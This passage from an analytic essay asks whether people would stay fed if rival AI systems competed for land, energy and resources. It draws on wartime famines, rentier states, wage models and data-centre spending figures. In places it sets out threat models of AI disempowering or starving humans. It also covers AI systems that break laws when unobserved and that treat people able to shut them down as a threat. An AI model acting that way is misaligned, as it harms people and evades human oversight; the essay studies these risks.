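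The record of rentier states is more mixed than this suggests. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) urges governments to tax AI use before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It states that most people in countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Oman at least. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource income of just over $8,000 per head between 1995 and 2014, and each had lived under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

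Eibl and Hertog find that credible threats of revolt pushed autocrats into building welfare states, especially in Oman. Norway, by contrast, was already a stable democracy with an efficient civil service when it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine's example of the Democratic Republic of Congo is weaker evidence, because most of the $24 trillion of minerals they mention is still in the ground and long wars have also impoverished the country.

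Rulers who do not need their people's taxes may therefore feed or neglect them, depending on what else restrains the rulers. This is only partly reassuring about AI systems, because a rentier state still needs human police and oil workers, and its ruler is human. In an AI rivalry, the fear of revolt that helped Omanis would be among the weakest restraints.

### How competition could use up what people need

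AI systems could also starve people without meaning to. Andrew Critch gave an early version of this idea in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his story, companies buy software that does their managers' jobs, because companies that refuse fall behind. The most automated firms start trading mainly with one another, and robots replace their workers, who receive generous retirement packages. For a while people enjoy very cheap goods. But the firms make deals faster than regulators can follow, and by the time people realize that the firms' goals do not include human survival, nobody can stop them. The firms gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need.

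Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, managers lose their jobs first; in another, engineers do; and in a third, banks automate to keep up. They all end the same way because competition rewards whoever automates fastest. He concludes that people would need to reduce competitive pressure as well as give AI systems strong preferences against harming humans.

The story does not explain why software that faithfully served a company's shareholders would let them run out of air. Its ending requires either systems with the wrong goals or a failure to agree, in which every firm wants all of them to slow down but none dares to go first. Both are more likely in an AI rivalry, where humans do not control the systems and each group has reason to fear the others.

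Competition might produce the wrong goals. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks argues that selection usually favours selfish species over those that help other species, and that the same could happen among AI systems. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with colleagues, selection requires individuals that differ, pass on their characteristics, and spread at different rates. Companies create these conditions when they copy and modify the AI systems that perform best. A system that never breaks the law has fewer options than one that breaks it when it can avoid getting caught, so the less scrupulous system will win in some markets.

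The more of their output AI systems gave to people, the more strongly competition would work against them. Suppose two AI groups start out equal, reinvest everything they produce and grow by 50 percent a year. If one gives 1 percent of its output to people, it grows by 49.5 percent a year and after 20 years is about 6 percent smaller than its rival. If it gives 20 percent, it ends up only a quarter of its rival's size. The growth rate is invented, but the contrast shows why the size of human needs matters so much to this argument. Even a 6 percent disadvantage could be dangerous if the two groups went to war.

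A patient system could avoid any disadvantage by investing as much as its rival and postponing everything else it valued until the contest was over. The system would keep its values, but people would still need food during the contest.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a less visible way people could go hungry, through rising prices. If AI firms can earn more from land, energy and raw materials than people can, they will outbid people for these resources. If people's incomes doubled while this competition tripled the price of food, each person could buy a third less to eat. This resembles Amartya Sen's explanation of the Bengal famine.

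People could lose power without going hungry. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and use "absolute disempowerment" for a world in which people struggle to meet basic needs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also considers a future in which humans stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose their influence. If people are no longer useful, that is a much stronger reason to expect them to lose influence than to expect them to go hungry. For people to starve, some AI group must also take or destroy the resources that keep them alive. A group fighting for survival is more likely to do that than one with no serious rivals.

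### Values, property and the need for workers

The most direct protection would be to train AI systems to care for people whether or not people are useful. In wartime, political standing protected civilians better than usefulness did, and such training would give all humans a similar standing. But the philosopher Simon Goldstein stresses in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* how hard this is. A system learns its goals from a training process that rewards some behaviour, instead of having developers write them in directly, and the reward may not match what the developers meant. A goal that works in training can also lead to unexpected behaviour elsewhere.

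Successful training might not be enough either. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if each system did what its operators asked, the economy as a whole could drift away from human needs, because operators under competitive pressure keep asking for an advantage over their rivals. An AI group devoted to one country or one set of owners might also do little for anyone else, as the British government did little for Bengal.

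Human ownership offers a second source of supplies. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper on liability for AI agents, responds to fears of disempowerment by arguing that the money from automation has to go somewhere. Governments could redistribute it, especially to people who lose their jobs, and humans could still vote and regulate AI. This is a good answer while elected governments control the police and the courts. Kulveit and colleagues object that people who live on state payments lose the leverage that paying taxes gave them. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxed AI heavily to support its citizens could fall behind countries that did not.

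Neither objection shows that redistribution would fail, and Norway's oil fund is evidence that it can work. But property and votes protect people only if somebody honours them. German families, for example, lost most of their wartime savings. If AI systems that humans did not control were competing with each other, shares in an AI company might be worth even less than those savings were.

AI systems would also need human workers for some time. Drago and Laine expect that people might still earn money from manual work until robots improve, much as oil states need workers to extract the oil. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. During this period, an AI group that let its technicians starve would damage itself.

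This protection covers only the workers an AI group needs, and the wartime record suggests that their dependants would get less. It could also end suddenly. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before machines can do every task. Rising wages could make people feel secure shortly before they lost their bargaining power. People may also stop training for jobs they expect machines to take over, which would make them less useful sooner.

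The period would last longer if AI development stalled. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment, including Kulveit and colleagues' account, and notes that they all assume uninterrupted AI progress. War makes that assumption less safe. Fighting that destroyed chip factories and power stations might force AI groups to keep relying on people, although it would also destroy things that people need.

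### Would a bargain be cheaper than conflict?

War wastes resources that the two sides could have shared. Goldstein applies a standard model of this problem to a conflict between AI systems and humanity. Suppose they are competing for 100 units of resources, each has an even chance of winning, and war would destroy 20 units. Each side would get an average of 40 units from fighting. Both would do better with any division that gave them more than 40 each, such as an equal split.

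Goldstein nevertheless concludes that war between AI systems and humans is fairly likely. The two sides might disagree about who would win, since AI abilities are hard to measure and no earlier war offers a guide. If each thought it had a 70 percent chance of winning, each would expect 56 units from fighting, and no division of 100 units could satisfy both.

A rapid shift in power would make agreement harder still. If people had an even chance of winning now but only one chance in ten next year, they could expect just 8 units from a war next year. The AI systems could reopen any agreement once they were stronger, so people would have a reason to attack while they still could. Some compromises would themselves shift power. For example, accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI system.

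Even if war broke out, both sides might gain from limiting it. Human enemies have sometimes spared each other's civilians because each had civilians of its own to lose. Goldstein points out that AI systems may have no civilians or cities for an enemy to spare in return. He suggests deliberately creating common interests, for example by giving AI systems a territory of their own or letting them own property and trade with people. Trade would help only if people had something to sell.

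Bargaining would offer people much less if AI systems were vastly stronger. Suppose the AI systems had a 99.9 percent chance of winning and war would destroy only 0.1 percent of the resources. By the same arithmetic, a deal would leave people with between 0.1 and 0.2 of the 100 units. Whether they could live on that depends on how large the total was and how much of it they needed. Goldstein thinks the model stops applying at such extremes, because people don't negotiate with ants. If the burden of reaching and enforcing an agreement were greater than the damage people could do, the AI systems would have no reason to negotiate.

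His model also leaves out conflict between AI systems. Rival AI groups could make peace by dividing resources that people had been using, as Germany and the Soviet Union agreed to divide Poland in 1939. People would be safer if they had something that more than one group wanted, because the groups might then compete for their support. Peace would still help people indirectly, since the groups would have less need to seize land and energy if they weren't fighting.

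### How far the wartime comparison holds

Even wartime leaders who starved millions kept farms and waterworks running, because they and their armies needed food and clean water. AI systems would need neither, so a shortage would not alert them to a problem or give them a reason to fix it.

The motive behind the Hunger Plan was to feed the German army. An army of machines would not eat grain, so that motive would disappear. It also would not take young men away from the harvest, though it might still compete with farmers for land, electricity and fertilizer ingredients, as the makers of explosives did in Germany and Japan.

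An AI group that had no use for food would also have less reason than the Germans did to stop people growing it. Many people in the occupied Soviet Union survived because the Germans could not prevent them from walking to the villages to trade for food. An AI group could use surveillance to stop such trade, but an indifferent one might not bother. Being left alone would do little for most city dwellers, who have no land, and modern farms need fuel and fertilizer that AI groups might want for themselves.

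Most governments were also drawn from the population they were feeding. In an AI rivalry, people might be closer to the position of Poles or Ukrainians under German rule, who could not count on their rulers' loyalty. Kulveit and colleagues write that past systems eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs. The war years do not support this claim for conquered people. Germany starved millions of prisoners and civilians, and its regime fell only when the Allied armies defeated it. Rulers were in danger when they failed the people they depended on, but AI systems might not depend on people at all.

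But the Nazis also murdered Jews whose labour they needed, out of hatred. AI systems have no obvious reason to hate people, although they might treat people who could shut them down as a threat. Developers can also shape and test a system's goals before giving it control of anything important, which the subjects of wartime rulers could never do with their rulers.

Finally, wartime rulers expected to need workers and taxpayers again after the war, and some had reason to fear a trial if they lost. An AI rivalry might have no foreseeable end, and a group that did not need people during the contest would probably not need them afterwards. A decisive victory would relieve the pressure to use every resource for the struggle, but it would leave people entirely dependent on the winner's goals. Drago and Laine make a similar objection to hopes that a single company or country will win the race to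 build AI, because nobody could do anything if the winner turned out to be corrupt.

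## How large a claim human needs would make on an AI war economy

Whether people survived a contest among AI systems would also depend on how many resources it took to keep them alive. AI systems with a slight preference for supplying people might do so only while it took few resources. People need little energy compared with what the world economy uses, but they need a lot of land.

### Energy and land

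A person who eats 2,300 kilocalories a day takes in energy at a rate of about 111 watts. For 8.3 billion people, that comes to 0.92 terawatts (trillion watts). The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* puts world energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, an average of 19 terawatts. The energy in everyone's food therefore equals about 5 percent of that supply.

Crops grow on sunlight, so the energy in food doesn't come out of the 19 terawatts, but farms and homes do use fuel and electricity. The table gives rough allowances for a bare minimum.

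| Need | Allowance | Terawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen fertilizer | about 110 million tons a year, roughly present use | 0.2 |
| Farm machines, milling and transport | 50 watts per person | 0.4 |
| Household water | 50 litres per person a day, all from desalinated seawater | 0.1 |
| Heating | 15 square metres per person, for half the world's people | 0.7 |
| Cooking and hot water | 100 watts per person | 0.8 |
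| **Total** | | **2.2** |

These allowances come to about 11 percent of present energy supply. They could easily be wrong by half, and they leave out medicine, metals and repairs. They also assume that rain and rivers keep watering the crops. Farms take about 2,800 cubic kilometres of water a year, and desalinating that much would require more than a terawatt of additional power.

Farming occupies about 4.8 billion hectares, more than a third of the world's ice-free land, and most of that is pasture. Much less land could feed everyone. An average hectare of grain yields about 4 tons a year, enough calories for 16 people, or perhaps 10 after allowing for seed, losses and other crops. At that rate, a plain diet for everyone would take 830 million hectares, about half of present cropland and 6 percent of ice-free land.

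Measured by the electricity it could generate, land is by far the larger claim. A solar farm in a sunny place generates about 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. The tenth of a hectare that feeds one person could therefore supply 10,000 watts of electricity, about 90 times the energy in that person's food. All 830 million hectares could supply 83 terawatts, more than four times the world's present energy supply.

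AI systems would have little reason to build their first solar farms on farmland, since the Sahara alone covers about 900 million hectares. But growth could soon use up the empty land. If energy supply doubled six times, to about 1,200 terawatts, the 2.2 terawatts that people need would shrink from 11 percent of the total to less than 0.2 percent. Solar farms producing that much would cover about 12.2 billion of the world's 13 billion hectares of ice-free land. The remaining land would be just enough to grow a plain human diet, and a seventh doubling would require power from the sea, from space or from nuclear reactors. Heat would limit the use of reactors, because 1,200 terawatts of it would warm the planet about as strongly as the carbon dioxide people have added so far.

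#### Why a small claim might still go unmet

Even if meeting human needs takes a shrinking share of output, people are protected only if somebody is willing to provide that share. At 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, solar electricity from one person's plot would sell for about $1,750 a year, while grain from the same plot is worth about $100. Today the cost of panels and wiring absorbs most of that revenue, and sunny land is plentiful, so farmland stays affordable. If robots could build panels cheaply and land ran short, anyone who wanted the plot for food would have to outbid those who wanted it for power.

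Germany could also have spared the grain to feed the victims of 1941. Giving the 2 million Soviet prisoners of war who died by February 1942 a diet of 2,300 kilocalories a day from October to January would have taken about 166,000 tons of grain, roughly a twentieth of what the Germans collected in occupied Soviet territory in an average year.

### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Most people buy their food and heat with money they earn by working. In 2025 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued, in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, that they might not be able to go on doing so. He was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can replace human workers in every task. His argument uses a standard formula for output:

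output = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

L is labour, K is capital such as machines and buildings, W is land or any other resource that investment cannot increase, and A is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling L, K and W doubles output. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output. AGI amounts to an enormous increase in L, and the more workers share the same land and machines, the less each one adds.

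Suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. If AGI multiplies the workforce by 1,000 and nothing else changes, wages fall by 94 percent. Barnett warns that this simple version could mislead, because AGI would also help build machines and improve technology. If capital also grows 1,000-fold, wages fall by only half, and doubling the technology term, A, would return them to their original level.

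Barnett thinks technology could keep wages up for many years. But technology cannot improve forever, since growth of just 1 percent a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years. Once progress slows, scarce land and energy would push wages down. In an economy of humans alone, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because workers starve and labour becomes scarce, but machines could keep working at wages that would not feed a person. Barnett guesses a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence by 2045 and two in three by 2125.

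The earlier date requires AI workers to multiply much faster than factories, railways and technology over the next two decades, because physical limits are too distant to matter by then. Such growth is possible but far from certain. The long-run argument depends heavily on how much land matters. If workers now earn 30 times subsistence and the exponent on land is 0.1, labour and capital would have to grow about 600 trillion-fold before wages fell to subsistence. With an exponent of 0.3, they would have to grow about 84,000-fold. Landowners and other resource owners receive a small share of income today, which favours the lower exponent, but their share could rise as land ran short. Food would also become unaffordable before most other goods did, because it takes so much land to produce.

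#### Two replies

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, using a model in which computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. A worker earns at most what the computing power needed to do the same work would cost. Some workers could lose, but total wages could not fall below their pre-AGI level, because people could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they had produced before. Wages would still shrink towards zero as a share of income, because computing power would keep growing while the population would not.

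Restrepo concedes that this reasoning fails if other resources are scarce, since the zone would have to compete for them. He adds that people own the land, so their combined income from wages and rents would still rise. In an AI rivalry, the AI groups might not have to respect human ownership. The zone would also need at least 830 million hectares and some way to keep the AI groups out.

The second reply is that people will pay extra for human work. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, describes an experiment in which buyers spent real money on an art print. They would pay much more for a unique print if a person had made it. That premium shrank when they learned there were 500 copies, but the number of copies did not affect what they would pay for an AI print. Imas suggests that human contact could preserve many jobs, such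 as that of a doctor who delivers a diagnosis and comforts the patient.

Trammell is less hopeful. He says a medieval Mongolian economist might have predicted that people with enough yurts and yogurt would spend all their money on singers. People instead found new things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible. Imas says no data exist to settle the question. But only people prefer human company. If they earned money from one another and spent part of it on food grown by machines, money would steadily leave the human economy, and AI groups would have no reason to send it back by hiring singers.

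### People with assets and people without

Low wages would matter less to people with other income. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to destroy wages and make most people much richer, because even small investments would grow enormously. They admit that people with almost no capital might "perhaps even starve", but consider this risk small for citizens of rich democracies. Rich countries now spend 15 to 35 percent of output on pensions, health care and other social programmes, up from less than a tenth early in the twentieth century, and the three authors expect that share to keep rising. They run a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in these predictions being true.

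Whether people could afford what they need would depend heavily on the kind of assets they owned. Suppose food, heat and housing cost a person $2,000 a year, and automation raises the cost to $6,000 while cutting a wage of $10,000 to $1,000. Someone with no savings could then buy only a sixth of what they need. Someone with $50,000 in shares that used to pay $2,500 a year might now receive $25,000. Someone with $50,000 in a bank account that still paid $2,500 would have $3,500 a year including wages, and would have to spend their savings to survive. Many people in poor countries own neither shares nor much land, and their governments could not easily tax AI companies based elsewhere.

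Barnett and his co-authors compare humanity's future to the situation of Qatar's citizens, who receive minimum pensions of more than $5,700 a month while migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce. Qatar's citizens can live on other people's work because their state controls the gas, the police and the army, but in an AI rivalry the AI groups would control the equivalents. Barnett himself warns in the earlier article that people could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

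### Is the data-centre boom like a war?

Companies are already spending heavily on data centres, though AI systems are not yet fighting over resources such as farmland. In *World War AI*, an essay for investors, Ben Hunt (2025) compares this spending with the Second World War. He writes that the war cost the United States $296 billion, or about $4 trillion in today's money, and that the country will spend $4 trillion to $5 trillion on AI over the next four years. He expects households to go short of credit, electricity and jobs as a result.

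Hunt acknowledges that the economy is much larger now and puts the AI spending at about 15 percent of output. But he divides four years of spending by one year's output, and the yearly figure is 3 to 4 percent. The same method would put the cost of the war at nearly 150 percent of American output in 1943, which was about $200 billion.

The table compares yearly spending in the United States. The figure for late 2026 comes from Klein's *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (2026) and covers all business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings. The figures for railways, telecoms and the long-run AI scenario are estimates by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, reported in EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026).

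| Spending | Period | Percentage of output per year |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms and fibre-optic cable | 1996–2003 | 1.1 |
| Railways | 1870–1890 | 2.2 |
| Computers, telecoms equipment and data centres | third quarter of 2026 | 2.5 |
| AI infrastructure, Van Nieuwerburgh's central scenario | 2025–2032 | 3.6 |
| Military spending | 1944 | 42 |

Van Nieuwerburgh says his historical figures use different bases, and the one for railways leaves out locomotives and wagons. Correcting for these differences could not bring AI spending close to the wartime burden. The increase in spending is even smaller than the total, because the spending Klein measures already averaged 1.3 percent of output between 2009 and 2024. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026) reports that large technology companies alone are expected to spend about $800 billion in 2026 and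 $1 trillion in 2027. Part of this goes to projects outside the United States.

#### What households have lost so far

American households as a whole are not yet consuming less. Consumer spending rose at an annual rate of 3.8 percent in the third quarter (Rainey 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). Imports help explain why the AI boom has not forced a cut, since foreign factories are supplying much of the equipment, as American factories did for wartime Britain. *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser 2026) finds that AI-related imports subtracted about as much from growth in the national accounts as AI investment added.

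Hunt's argument about jobs is stronger. The war gave work to millions of unemployed Americans, whereas he expects AI to create no net new jobs. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that total real wages rose only 0.6 percent over the past year and attributes much of the growth in consumption to richer households' gains on shares. But Hunt exaggerates wartime hardship when he writes that the government introduced rationing because markets had failed to prevent widespread hunger. Americans bought more food per person during the war than before it.

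House building shows the clearest sign of a squeeze, though the cause is uncertain. It fell at an annual rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Rainey attributes the fall to competition from data centres, while Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes it to high mortgage rates. Both could be right, because heavy borrowing for data centres may have raised interest rates. The National Memo mentions reports that builders cannot find workers, partly because of deportations. During the war, by contrast, ordinary house building stopped almost completely.

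Memory chips are the nearest equivalent to the steel and aluminium that ran short in 1941. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency expects a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need to last until at least the end of 2027. According to The National Memo, prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter, after falling for decades. That figure covers what businesses paid. Phones and laptops use memory from many of the same manufacturers, so households have probably paid more too, but that figure doesn't measure how much more.

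#### Electricity

The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about 1.7 percent of the world total of 28,600 terawatt-hours given in DevelopmentAid's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027* (2026). Their demand matters more in the United States, where they accounted for about half of that year's growth in electricity use, according to Energy Connects' *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says*.

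Hunt predicts that data centres will take 22 to 25 percent of American electricity by 2030. This assumes they use 1,250 terawatt-hours in the United States, a third more than the 950 the IEA projects for data centres worldwide. Even if American data centres used 70 percent of the IEA's total, the share Hunt uses for 2028, they would take only about 13 percent of the country's electricity.

He also blames data centres for higher household electricity bills. The IEA finds that data centres can raise prices where power is scarce, but can lower them where power stations and grids have spare capacity, because more customers share the fixed costs. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) reports that the war in the Middle East has also made generation more expensive in many regions. A higher bill in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of rationing by AI companies.

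The world's data centres currently draw an average of 55 gigawatts, about a seventeenth of the food energy that 8.3 billion people need. The IEA expects their energy use to double in roughly five years. If it kept doubling at that pace, data centres would take more than 40 years to use as much energy as the whole world does today. Their energy use could grow much faster if AI systems built their own power stations and chip factories.
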